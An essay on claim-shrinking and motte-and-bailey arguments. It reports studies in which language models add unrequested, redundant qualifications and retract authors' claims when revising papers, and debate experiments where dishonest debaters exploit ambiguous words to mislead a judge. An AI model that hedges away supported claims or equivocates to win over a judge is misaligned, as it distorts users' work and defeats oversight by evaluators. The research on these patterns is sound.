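The best-known illustration of a claim shrinking to nothing is in *Theology & Falsification*, a short paper by the philosopher Antony Flew, first published in an Oxford undergraduate journal in 1950. Two explorers find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One believes that a gardener tends it and the other doesn't. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but still detect no one. The believer then says that the gardener also can't be touched, heard or smelled, and doesn't feel electric shocks. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none at all.

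Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications" and thought theology was especially prone to it. Someone tells us that God loves us as a father loves his children. Then a child dies of throat cancer, and we hear that God's love is not merely human love, or that it is inscrutable. Flew asked what would have to happen before a believer could rightly conclude that God does not love us.

He argues that to assert p is to deny not-p. Anything that would count against p is therefore part of what not-p means, and someone who knows what not-p means more or less knows what p means. If nothing would count against p, then a person who utters p denies nothing and so asserts nothing.

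Flew accepted some qualifications. The hero of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man*, for example, could not be seen, but he was otherwise an ordinary man whom a dog could smell and a fence could stop. Flew thought people usually stop qualifying in time, but he worried that they might give up the whole assertion without noticing, which is easy when each step is small.

The philosophers R. M. Hare and Basil Mitchell replied to Flew in a symposium, *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, but took a different approach. He described a lunatic who is convinced that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to many kindly dons, but he attributes their kindness to cunning. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet he is plainly wrong about dons and the rest of us are right.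 Hare invented the word "blik" for an outlook that no evidence can dislodge. He thought that everybody has bliks, such as his own confidence that his car's steering would not fail, and that having the right ones matters a great deal.

Flew, in *Flew's Response to Hare*, objected that religious people mean to make assertions about the universe, and that their other beliefs rely on these being assertions. If "You ought to, because it is God's will" means no more than "You ought to", mentioning God gives no reason, and Flew compared it to a dud cheque. He seems right about that, but Hare's example also exposes a weak step in Flew's own argument. "All dons want to murder me" is an ordinary false statement about dons, even though Hare's lunatic accepts no evidence against it. It would be better to ask what counts against a claim as worded than what its defender will admit counts against it.

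Mitchell's reply has more bearing on arguments in general. During a wartime occupation, a partisan meets a stranger who impresses him deeply and says he is secretly in command of the resistance. The partisan promises to trust him. Later the stranger sometimes helps the resistance and sometimes appears in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan still believes the stranger is on their side. He admits that the arrests count against this belief but denies that they settle the matter. Mitchell thought that theologians treat suffering the same way, and that nobody can fix in advance how long such trust remains reasonable. It depends partly on how good the original reason for the trust was.

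Instead of shrinking a claim, an arguer can leave it unchanged and admit that the objection has some force. Utilitarians often do this when they accept that a counterexample is awkward but keep the theory. This is a poor strategy for a generator if the judge can only uphold or dismiss an objection, because the judge might well treat the admission as grounds for upholding it, whereas a narrower claim that the objection misses would survive.

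### Twelve models revise a paragraph

Readers seldom see the first draft of a published argument. Revisions by a language model are easier to study because researchers can compare the text before and after. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They asked twelve models, eight versions of OpenAI's GPT and four from other developers, to revise each paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. They provided only the paragraph and a few words about where it came in the paper. They call a change defensive if it narrows or questions the authors' claims without support in that material.

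Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, measured the changes by giving each sentence one of seven labels. Three of the labels count as ungrounded qualifications: statements about what the results do not show, doubts that the source does not raise, and vague restrictions to "the evaluated settings". A limitation that the source mentions gets a separate label and does not count. The main measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

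The same coder also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and decided what each rewrite had done with them:

- **Kept:** the claim has about the same strength and scope as before.
- **Strengthened:** it is broader, firmer or more definite.
- **Weakened:** it is still there, but more tentative or partial, as when "causes" becomes "may contribute to".
- **Scoped:** it now covers only the settings, data or conditions in the study.
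- **Retracted:** the rewrite denies it, calls it unproven, or allows it only in a narrower form.
- **Dropped:** it has disappeared.

The authors' original paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The rate was 0.02 in GPT-4o's rewrites, 0.29 in GPT-5.5's and 0.94 in those of GPT-6-astra, the newest GPT model in the study. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9 per cent of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1.0 per cent. It weakened or narrowed a further 38 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

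One of the papers tested a method for finding which input words a language model relies on. It explained one result by saying that the important words were easier to find in simpler datasets. GPT-5.5 left this explanation unchanged and limited a different sentence to "the evaluated configurations". GPT-6-astra wrote that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

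The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. A second language model's labels for ungrounded qualifications matched the first's fairly well, scoring 0.66 where 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of the rewrites, two other models' labels for retracted claims scored only 0.35 and 0.71, but both models also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

### What sets off the retreat

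The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, every model stayed close to the level of the originals, even if the request mentioned a leading conference. Asking for a rewrite that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect in a single rewrite, leading GPT-6-astra to retract 9.5 per cent of the claims. When they asked it to maximize the paper's chance of acceptance, it retracted only 0.8 per cent. The models seem to have responded more to expected criticism than to the importance of getting the paper accepted.

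GPT-6-astra added ungrounded qualifications even when the prompt did not mention review. When the researchers asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added about 80 per cent as many as when they asked for one that would hold up under review, and it retracted claims about as often. When they asked it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it added about half as many. Any prompt that invited this model to check its claims had some effect.

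Other requests have the opposite effect. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which two models were told to make carefully hedged paragraphs more polished and compelling for a top journal. The revisions overstated the evidence in all 45 cases. Published research shows no general trend towards defensive writing either. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 per cent less common in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, though *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found more hedging in medical preprints.

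The retreat was much larger when the models had a review to answer. Liao and colleagues had four models criticize each paragraph as a peer reviewer would, revise it in response, and repeat the process twice. The table gives the percentage of the authors' original claims that each model had retracted after each round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 10.2 |
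| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3 | 21.4 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol each retracted only 0.6 per cent of the claims in a single rewrite. In one chain, the authors' statement that their network "has better stability properties" became a statement that they did not claim this.

The set-up encouraged such concessions, because the models had to address the criticisms and could not add results, analyses or citations. But Claude Opus 5.5 worked under the same rules and retracted far less. GPT-6-astra's figures were lower in later rounds, but more of the original claims had vanished altogether by then, so the drop doesn't mean that it had restored them. Across the four models, the share of claims missing from the text rose from 7–9 per cent after one round to 24–30 per cent after three. The researchers read twelve of the missing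 claims and judged about a third of the losses defensive. About half had disappeared as the models turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope. The paragraphs also grew to two or three times their original length.

If writers shrink their claims in response to objections, a writer who never sees the objections should shrink them less. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, tested this on 25 short business drafts that a model had to expand into reports. One draft set a target of cutting the average processing time from 14 days to five. The report added that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives, which nobody had suggested. Another language model, acting as assessor, counted 59 such defensive statements across the reports. When Chang had one agent raise objections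 and another pass on only those that readers were likely to share, the count fell to 2.

Telling the writer which objections to ignore was not enough. In an earlier trial, Chang gave the writer every objection with an estimate of how likely a reader was to raise it, and the writer still answered one estimated at 10 per cent. The study is small, and no human checked the counts. A similar filter might help a generator that is answering a critic, but only if the filter let every serious objection through.

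### When the retreat was right

Some of the original claims were probably too strong. To check, Liao and colleagues asked two PhD students to compare 58 claims with the full papers. GPT-6-astra had rewritten these claims when asked to address reviewers' concerns. The students agreed that the model had retracted 18 of them. They both considered 13 of the retractions warranted and one unnecessary, and they disagreed about the other four or gave some other verdict. None of the 18 was a claim that both students thought the paper supported.

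This is a good record for a model that had seen only one paragraph of each paper, but it did make mistakes. GPT-6-astra wrote of one paper that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but the paper's readability scores confirmed that the plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others do. The students also identified fewer retractions than the automatic coder did. The coder counted 46 among the same 58 claims, while at least one student saw a retraction in only 28.

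The added qualifications did worse. The students examined 60 of them, 36 by GPT-6-astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both judged 36 of the 60 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant qualification is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. It doesn't narrow the claim any further. It mainly protects the paragraph, because a critic who raises the point will find it already conceded.

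Human peer review also makes authors more cautious, but apparently in a different way. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare 446 clinical trial reports before and after review. The average number of sentences admitting a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87, while the proportion of hedging words such as "might" and "suggest" barely changed, from 2.06 to 2.13 per cent. In the two reports they read closely, reviewers had asked for some statements to be toned down and others to be made firmer. The software could not measure whether the new limitations were worth mentioning. But the authors knew their trials and could name real weaknesses, whereas a model given a single paragraph can often do little more than guess at them.

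### What the reviewers rewarded

Reviewers' scores may encourage the habit of adding redundant qualifications. Liao and colleagues had two language models score the paragraphs from 1 to 10. For all four writers, the versions that addressed reviewers' concerns scored higher overall than the polished versions, by between 0.69 and 1.29 points. GPT-6-astra's scored 1.84 points higher for soundness. The AI reviewers complained more often that its rewrites were too cautious, but even in reviews with this complaint, the rewrites scored higher overall than its polished versions.

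The two versions differed in other ways, so the researchers also had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from the text. Across 144 pairs, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of the drop is reasonable, because the reviewers had instructions to check whether the claims matched the evidence, and a claim without its restriction may go beyond it. Scores also fell further when the cuts were longer, so lost content may explain part of the drop. But most of the qualifications the students examined were redundant, and it is hard to see why a paragraph should lose marks for omitting them.

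The AI reviewers gave the defensive versions higher marks for clarity, but four PhD students who read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs found the defensive ones harder to read. On a seven-point scale for ease of reading, they rated the defensive versions 5.05 and the polished ones 5.75. They also thought the authors seemed less certain of their claims in the defensive versions, though they answered every comprehension question correctly for both. Four readers are too few to show what readers in general would think, but a system that used only AI reviewers would have missed their difficulty.

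Liao and colleagues prompted finished models and did not train any on these scores. They cannot tell which part of GPT-6-astra's training produced its habits, so their results show that selection by reviewers like these would favour defensive writing, but not that such selection caused it.

AI reviewers don't reward every kind of caution. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and a tentative one, and told it to leave the scope of the claims and the evidence unchanged. The tentative versions contained 13.6 hedging words per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8. The six AI reviewers each gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the tentative one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 per cent only in the tentative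 one.

A narrow claim can still sound confident, so these results need not conflict with those of Liao and colleagues. "These comparisons do not establish that shorter inputs are easier to interpret," for example, is firm but commits its author to very little. The comparison between the two studies is loose because they used mostly different reviewers, and one dealt with paragraphs and the other with whole papers. Together, though, they suggest that a generator would do best with AI reviewers by making narrow claims confidently.

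In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert provide the closest evidence about philosophical argument. They asked nine models what to do in 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified the kind of argument each model gave and asked the standard critical questions for that kind. Only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. When the models retreated at all, they usually added new conditions to a claim after a question had challenged it. The defences with the weakest grounds contained about 13 expressions of possibility per 1,000 words, compared with about 9 in the others.

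Here the judges gave lower marks for narrowing, probably because they were assessing something different. Liao and colleagues' reviewers saw only the revised paragraph and asked whether its claims matched its evidence, and a smaller claim is easier to match. The judges in the moral dilemmas could see the original argument and asked whether the defence gave it enough support, so a model that retreated could get a low mark. But as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge, their scoring records only whether a model narrowed its claim, not whether it was right to. A model that narrowed its claim in response to a good question could get the same low mark as one that did so to avoid the question.

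## Changing what the words mean under attack

In a definitional retreat, an arguer responds to an objection by keeping the sentence and changing what one of its words means. A careful reader can see a claim shrink when "all" becomes "most", but the text may not show that a word has changed its meaning. The arguer can also return to the old meaning once the critic has gone, without rewriting anything.

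### One sentence and two claims

Suppose a fundraiser argues that everyone always acts from self-interest, so nobody gives to charity without getting something back. The fundraiser concludes that charities should stop appealing to people's consciences and offer donors rewards.

A critic brings up the soldier who threw himself on a grenade. The fundraiser responds by redefining "self-interest" as doing what one most wants. The critic can't find a counterexample, because if the soldier had run away, the fundraiser would have said that he most wanted to run away. The judge dismisses the objection, and a page later the fundraiser repeats that charities should offer rewards because everyone acts from self-interest.

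But this recommendation doesn't follow from the claim that survived. A donor may want food for a stranger's child more than anything else her money could buy. She acts from self-interest in the new sense, but she needs no reward. The recommendation depends on the bold reading, that people always aim at their own benefit, and the soldier is still a counterexample to that.

The fundraiser might protest that he hasn't changed the meaning of "self-interest" and has only explained what self-interest is. But then his explanation could be wrong, and it seems to be. An alcoholic who finishes a bottle of whisky may knowingly act against his own interest while doing what he most wants to do. This example refutes the fundraiser's claim if he means it as a theory of self-interest. He could make the claim irrefutable by treating it as a new definition, but it would then no longer support his advice to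 charities.

He would have given up more by openly conceding that people are only mostly selfish. He would then have had to keep saying "mostly", and he could have recommended rewards only for most donors.

### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel gave this pattern its usual name, the motte-and-bailey doctrine, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). He compares certain doctrines to a medieval castle with a stone tower on a mound (the motte) and pleasant land around it (the bailey). Everyone wants to live in the bailey, but only a ditch protects it. Under serious attack, the inhabitants retreat to the dank but nearly impregnable motte, then go back out when the attackers give up. Supporters of a motte-and-bailey doctrine likewise assert exciting claims that they can't defend and fall back on dull ones that they can. The doctrine survives through what Shackel calls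 "systematic vacillation" between the two.

The simplest case is a single ambiguous sentence that expresses an exciting falsehood on one reading and a trivial truth on the other. Shackel calls this a Troll's Truism. One of his examples is "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like a claim that nothing is right or wrong independently of what a culture decides. When challenged, the speaker says that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which society obviously influences.

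Shackel's main example is Michel Foucault's redefinition of "truth". Foucault wrote that truth is already power, and that we should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces the word with this definition throughout a passage and finds that only mundane remarks about social institutions remain.

A defender could reply that Foucault was proposing a theory of truth, but Shackel argues that the theory would then be false. A correct theory of truth must imply that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If a sentence is true whenever a society's procedures produce it, then "The sun revolves around the earth" was true when such procedures produced it, and the sun really did revolve around the earth. The defender therefore faces the same choice as the fundraiser, between a false theory and a change of subject.

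Shackel's paper is a polemic, and Foucault's admirers can point out that he stated his definition openly. In a later note on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel replied that Foucault meant readers to take him as talking about truth, since he would otherwise have had no reason to use the word. Whether or not that is fair to Foucault, it is useful to ask why anyone who redefines a word still uses it.

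The note also corrects people who call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a kind of equivocation. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and to equivocate is to let a word change its meaning where the argument needs the meaning to stay fixed. The following argument equivocates:

- Everyone does what they most want, so everyone acts from self-interest.
- People who act from self-interest won't give without a reward.
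- Therefore nobody will give without a reward.

A doctrine, however, is a body of claims that its supporters may draw on in many separate arguments. One essay might soundly defend the modest claim (the motte) and another simply assert the bold one (the bailey), with no invalid step in either. Supporters may word the two claims differently, though the cases that matter most here are those in which they use the same words. Shackel says the basic fallacy that such a doctrine makes available is presenting arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. A critic who looks at one passage at a time can easily miss this.

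Shackel thinks that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it, which seems too strong. Most philosophical positions have a well-defended core and some more speculative claims around it. Someone who retreats to the core and stays there has simply made a concession. Returning later to the bolder claims is a fault only if they have no new argument for them.

The term became popular largely through the blogger Scott Alexander, who explained it again in 2014 in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. One of his examples is the "singularity". Some people say it is certain to come because the word only means a time when technology is too different for us to imagine, but otherwise they use it for a specific scenario in which machine intelligence explodes. Alexander thinks the trick works because people usually debate vague clouds of ideas rather than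 specific propositions. For example, if someone asks whether a quack remedy cures cancer, its defender can say that it gives patients hope, and the conversation drifts towards whether quackery is all bad.

Alexander also describes a mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, which he calls weak-manning, where a critic attacks the silliest people on the other side as if they represented everyone. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other of these moves indefinitely, so he advises them to drop the disputed word and say what they mean. A post on Econlib (2014) credits the philosopher John Searle with describing the motte-and-bailey as a move from the preposterous to the platitudinous and back.

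### Scotsmen and men of culture

Many claims defended this way have the form "All S are P", and a counterexample is an S that isn't P. Someone who wants to keep the sentence can broaden P to cover the counterexample, as the fundraiser did with "self-interest", or narrow S to exclude it, as Delta did when he denied that the hollow cube was a polyhedron.

Antony Flew, who told the story of the invisible gardener, also supplied the best-known case of shrinking S. In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975) he imagined a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a sex maniac in the English town of Sidcup and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about even worse behaviour by Angus McSporran of Aberdeen. He ought to weaken his claim, perhaps to one about most Scots, but instead he says that no true Scotsman would do such a thing. If behaving well is now part of being a true Scotsman,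 his claim can't be false, and it gives us no information about the people of Scotland.

The reader can at least tell from the word "true" that something has changed. The chauvinist also need not return to his original claim, although he probably will the next time he reads about a crime in Sidcup.

People may defend a sentence even after emptying it of its original meaning, partly because its words keep their associations. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new conceptual meaning but leave its emotional force largely intact (Aberdein, *Persuasive Definition*, 1998). CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and the crudeness of his conversation and concludes that he lacks culture. The other says that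 he is imaginative, sensitive and original, and therefore has far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker wants to attach the admiration that "culture" carries to different qualities.

Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, give the more political example of defining "racism" as any unequal treatment based on ethnicity, which extends the word's condemnation to many more acts. "Self-interest" works similarly, because it still sounds cynical when it means only that people do what they want. A reader who has accepted the harmless definition may end up thinking a little less of the soldier.

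Redefinition can still be useful. Physicists gave "work" a technical meaning, and this misleads nobody because they don't use it to draw conclusions about work in the everyday sense.

### Waiting to hear the objection

The fundraiser began with a bold meaning and changed it when the soldier came up. An arguer can do even better with strategic ambiguity, which means leaving the meaning open until the critic has chosen a target.

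Suppose someone argues that there are five primes between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If a critic disputes the first count, the arguer lists 2, 3 and 5, and if a critic disputes the second, the arguer lists 5 and 7. Each reply is reasonable, because "between" can include or exclude the endpoints, but no single reading of the word makes the whole argument work.

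| Where 5 belongs | Lower part | Upper part | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower part only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The upper count should be one |
| Upper part only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The lower count should be two |
| Both parts | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The total counts 5 twice |
| Neither part | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are too high |

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use a version of this example in *Writeup* and describe the general pattern. To establish Y, an arguer claims that X is true and that X implies Y. X has a true reading that doesn't imply Y, and a false reading that does. The arguer chooses the true reading when a critic challenges X, and the reading that implies Y when the critic challenges the step from X to Y. In the fundraiser's argument, X is "everyone acts from self-interest" and Y is "nobody gives without a reward".

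The team at OpenAI met this problem in the second half of 2019, while studying debate as a way to get reliable answers from experts whom a judge can't check. Two people who understood a tricky physics question debated it before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

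The first debates were free-form, and dishonest debaters often evaded the questions put to them. One, asked what would happen if an iceberg's density varied, claimed not to know what that meant and asked a new question to gain time. The team then made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to one specific claim. Dishonest debaters responded by saying they had meant whatever suited the part of the argument under challenge.

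In one debate, the question was about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or just the ice. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. The debater could therefore defend either step by choosing the meaning that made it true.

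The honest debater could point out the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. Explaining that a word has meant two things takes space, and the debaters had only 250 characters for an argument. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were ambiguous too. As a remedy, the team favoured letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not yet heard the objection.

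Barnes and colleagues do not say how often any of this happened, and they played most of these debates among themselves. But they were trying to make debate work, so they had no reason to exaggerate its failures. The character limit probably made the problem worse. With more room, a critic could ask what "the iceberg" meant, as the team acknowledges for simple cases. A debater can define "between" in a line, but the difficulty remains for concepts that take more explaining than the judge has time to read. These are common in philosophy, where people have written whole books on what "interest" or "freedom" means.

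### How ambiguity can spread without deceit

The dishonest debaters knew what they were doing. A generator doesn't have to, because ambiguous drafts will spread anyway if they survive more often.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts arguing for the same false conclusion, each in two steps. In 990 drafts the key word has one clear meaning, and one of the steps is faulty. In the other 10 the word is ambiguous, so each step is true on some reading. In every round a critic attacks one step at random, and a judge considers only that step. A clear draft therefore has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each round, while an ambiguous draft always survives. After three rounds about 124 clear drafts are left, and the ambiguous ones make up about 7 per cent of the total, up from 1 per cent. After ten rounds, on average, one clear draft is left along with all 10 ambiguous ones.

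The exact numbers mean little, because real critics don't choose their targets at random and clear arguments with no faulty step would also survive. The important assumption is that the judge considers each objection separately. A judge who compared the replies would notice that they had put 5 in both halves.

People can choose the convenient meaning of a word without intending to. Good readers try to interpret an unclear sentence in a way that makes it true. A language model rereading its draft after an objection may do the same, and so may the judge. This usually helps, but here it lets each step of the argument be read in whatever way makes that step true, even if the readings conflict.

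Human arguers do this by accident too. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes reading Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* and agreeing that there is no inner theatre where experiences are shown to the mind, then slipping back into thinking as if there were one. The commenter says the switch is only a very faint feeling. The pattern can also arise in a group where nobody switches claims. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online discussion in which some people argue for a bold claim and others, independently, for a modest one. When a critic attacks the bold claim, somebody else replies with the modest one. Several runs of the same model, each answering a different objection, could have the same effect.

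Shifts in what language models mean by the words in their arguments are hard to measure, because somebody has to decide what a word meant in each place. Changes of answer are much easier to count. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with counterarguments and recorded whether they kept their answers. Replies in which a model changed its answer contained roughly six times as many phrases such as "you are right" as replies in which it did not. A model that repeated its answer but meant something different by it would presumably be recorded as having kept its answer.

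There is also some evidence that models accept new meanings readily. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) asked models to translate sentences and supplied a new meaning for one word in each. The models often used the new meaning even when the instructions told them to ignore it. They used it 75 per cent of the time when the prompt introduced it with "means", and 57 per cent when the prompt used "may mean". Translating a sentence is very different from judging an argument, but a judge with the same habit might accept the fundraiser's definition of "self-interest" merely because he had stated it firmly.

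### When the accusation is unfair

An accusation of motte-and-bailey can itself be an immunizing stratagem. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives an example about the style of reasoning popular on the online forum LessWrong. A critic says this style means basing all one's thinking on explicit calculations. A defender links to articles from the forum's own community that recommend using emotion and intuition as well. The critic replies that those articles are just the motte, and after that nothing the defender quotes can count against the accusation.

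People who share a label often disagree. Some may always defend a sensible claim and others always a wild one, while a few switch between the two. Someone who has only defended the sensible claim will find it hard to prove that they aren't one of those who switch.

Shackel replies in his note that his charge is against a doctrine, so it can fairly apply to different people who say they support it. Some of them may make the bold claims while others give them cover by defending the modest ones. For example, the youth wings of Finnish political parties often say more radical things than the parties themselves, which can be useful to both. But the reply works only if the people share a doctrine and not just a label.

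One of Shackel's own examples shows how difficult it is to establish that someone has retreated from a bold claim to a trivial one. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal's hoax article in a cultural studies journal mocked the idea that the world has properties independent of human beings. The literary scholar Stanley Fish responded that sociologists of science believe in a real world and think only that our accounts of it are constructed. Shackel calls this a beautiful example of the retreat to a trivial truth, but he takes his statement of the bold claim from Sokal's parody. To show that Fish retreated, one would have to show that he, or the sociologists he was defending, had seriously asserted the bold claim.

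Some commenters on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggest sensible limits on the charge. One would make it only when the same person shifts between the bold and moderate claims within one work, or within several that are meant to be consistent. Another would ask the moderate to say publicly that the bold claim is false, and would become suspicious if they refused. The problem that different members of a group may hold different claims is less serious for a system that selects arguments, because a draft and all the replies made on its behalf count towards the survival of one argument, whether one copy of the model wrote them or twenty.

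A bold sentence can also be a fair summary of a modest claim. "Smoking kills" is short for the claim that smoking greatly raises the risk of several fatal diseases. Explaining this to a critic who mentions a healthy ninety-year-old smoker is not a trick, because the advice not to smoke follows from the modest claim. Shackel criticizes Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who called their book *The Social Construction of Reality* and explained early on that they meant the construction of belief. But they gave the explanation before any critic had asked for it, and most readers know that titles exaggerate. The book would be using a motte-and-bailey if it later drew conclusions that depend on society constructing reality itself.

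## Tests for whether a definition has moved

To tell a motte-and-bailey from a fair summary, a judge has to know whether a key word still means what it meant before the objection. Asking the arguer won't settle this, because people can change a word's meaning without noticing. Philosophers often suspect that two people who seem to disagree about free will or knowledge are only using the words differently, and they have methods for checking. A judge can adapt these methods to a single arguer who has just answered an objection.

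### The man and the squirrel

William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and moves so that the trunk always stays between them. James's companions agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been, but argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James said it depended on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time.

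The philosopher David Chalmers starts from this case in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If one of James's companions had thought the animal was a mouse, the companions could have had a real dispute over the same words. Verbal disputes can be important, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. Chalmers calls a dispute merely verbal when nothing that matters depends on the word.

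People often can't define their own words well enough to tell whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers therefore recommends a method of elimination, which doesn't require definitions. We ban the suspect word and check whether the parties still disagree about some part of their original dispute. If two people disagree about whether the butler is a murderer, we ban "murderer" and find that they disagree about whether he poisoned the wine, so their dispute is real. But people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else about it that they can describe without the word "planet", in which case their dispute is probably verbal.

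When each party offers a definition, Chalmers uses what he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. We call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using the plain word. The two may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, and then we know what they were arguing about. If they disagree only about which one deserves the name "freedom", Chalmers thinks they have nothing important left to settle, unless they are interested in the word itself.

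### From two speakers to one

Chalmers suggests using elimination on a single person's claim too, for example by asking a defender of free will to restate the view without that phrase. He also mentions the reverse of a verbal dispute, a verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. A definitional retreat is much like a verbal agreement between an arguer before the objection and the same arguer afterwards. A judge can look for one as follows:

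1. Write down what the arguer claimed before the objection, with any explanation of the key word and the conclusion the arguer drew.
2. Restate the earlier and later claims without the key word or its close synonyms.
3. List real or imagined cases on which the two restatements give different verdicts.
4. Restate the original conclusion in the same way, and check whether it still follows from the later claim.

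The judge needs a dated record for the first step, or the arguer can revise both versions together.

The fundraiser who says that everyone acts from self-interest didn't define the term at first, so he can insist that he always meant doing what one most wants. His original argument is better evidence of what he meant, because his conclusion about donors follows only if people aim at their own benefit. We can therefore restate the earlier claim as "everyone aims at their own benefit" and the later one as "everyone does what they most want".

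| Case | Aims at own benefit? | Does what he or she most wants? |
|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper raises his prices to earn more | Yes | Yes |
| A donor buys food for a stranger's child | No | Yes |
| The soldier throws himself on the grenade | No | Yes |
| A man burns down his own shop to ruin his neighbour's | No | Yes |

As the burning shop shows, the new sense is broad enough to count even self-destructive spite as self-interest. The fundraiser fails at the last step, because the donor in the table fits his later claim but gives without seeking any benefit.

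A difference in the third step isn't always a fault, because the arguer may not have decided about the case before. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* treats what a speaker means by a word as the result of a plan for using it, and plans can be incomplete. Someone who has always applied "sandwich" to grilled cheese and never to soup may have no plan for burritos until they learn that New York's tax authorities count them as sandwiches. An arguer who makes such a decision after an objection has made the word more precise. The judge should hold a difference against an arguer only if the case was already settled. The donor was a settled case for the fundraiser, because he had used his claim to show that people like her don't exist.

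### Free will without the phrase

The test is harder to apply to free will. Suppose a politician argues that criminals act of their own free will, and so deserve to suffer for their crimes even if punishing them deters nobody. A critic objects that if determinism is true, events before the criminals were born fixed every choice they made. The politician replies that a free action is just one the agent would not have done if they had chosen otherwise.

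The philosopher Frank Jackson, quoted in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, points out that a definition like this guarantees that there are free actions and that they are compatible with determinism. He remarks that he has turned interesting debates into "easy exercises in deductions from stipulative definitions".

The politician may originally have meant that criminals are the ultimate source of their choices. His conclusion doesn't prove he meant this, because philosophers disagree about what someone has to be like to deserve punishment. The judge can still compare the two senses by considering a thief who was hypnotized into wanting a stranger's watch. The thief would have left the watch alone if he had chosen to, so he acts freely in the later sense, but he isn't the ultimate source of his choice.

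The conclusion about punishment now needs another premise, that anyone who would have acted differently if they had chosen to can deserve to suffer for what they did. Some philosophers would accept something like this, but the hypnotized thief is a reason to doubt it. The politician now has to defend a premise that was hidden in his definition, and the critic can attack it directly, though the test doesn't settle whether he is right.

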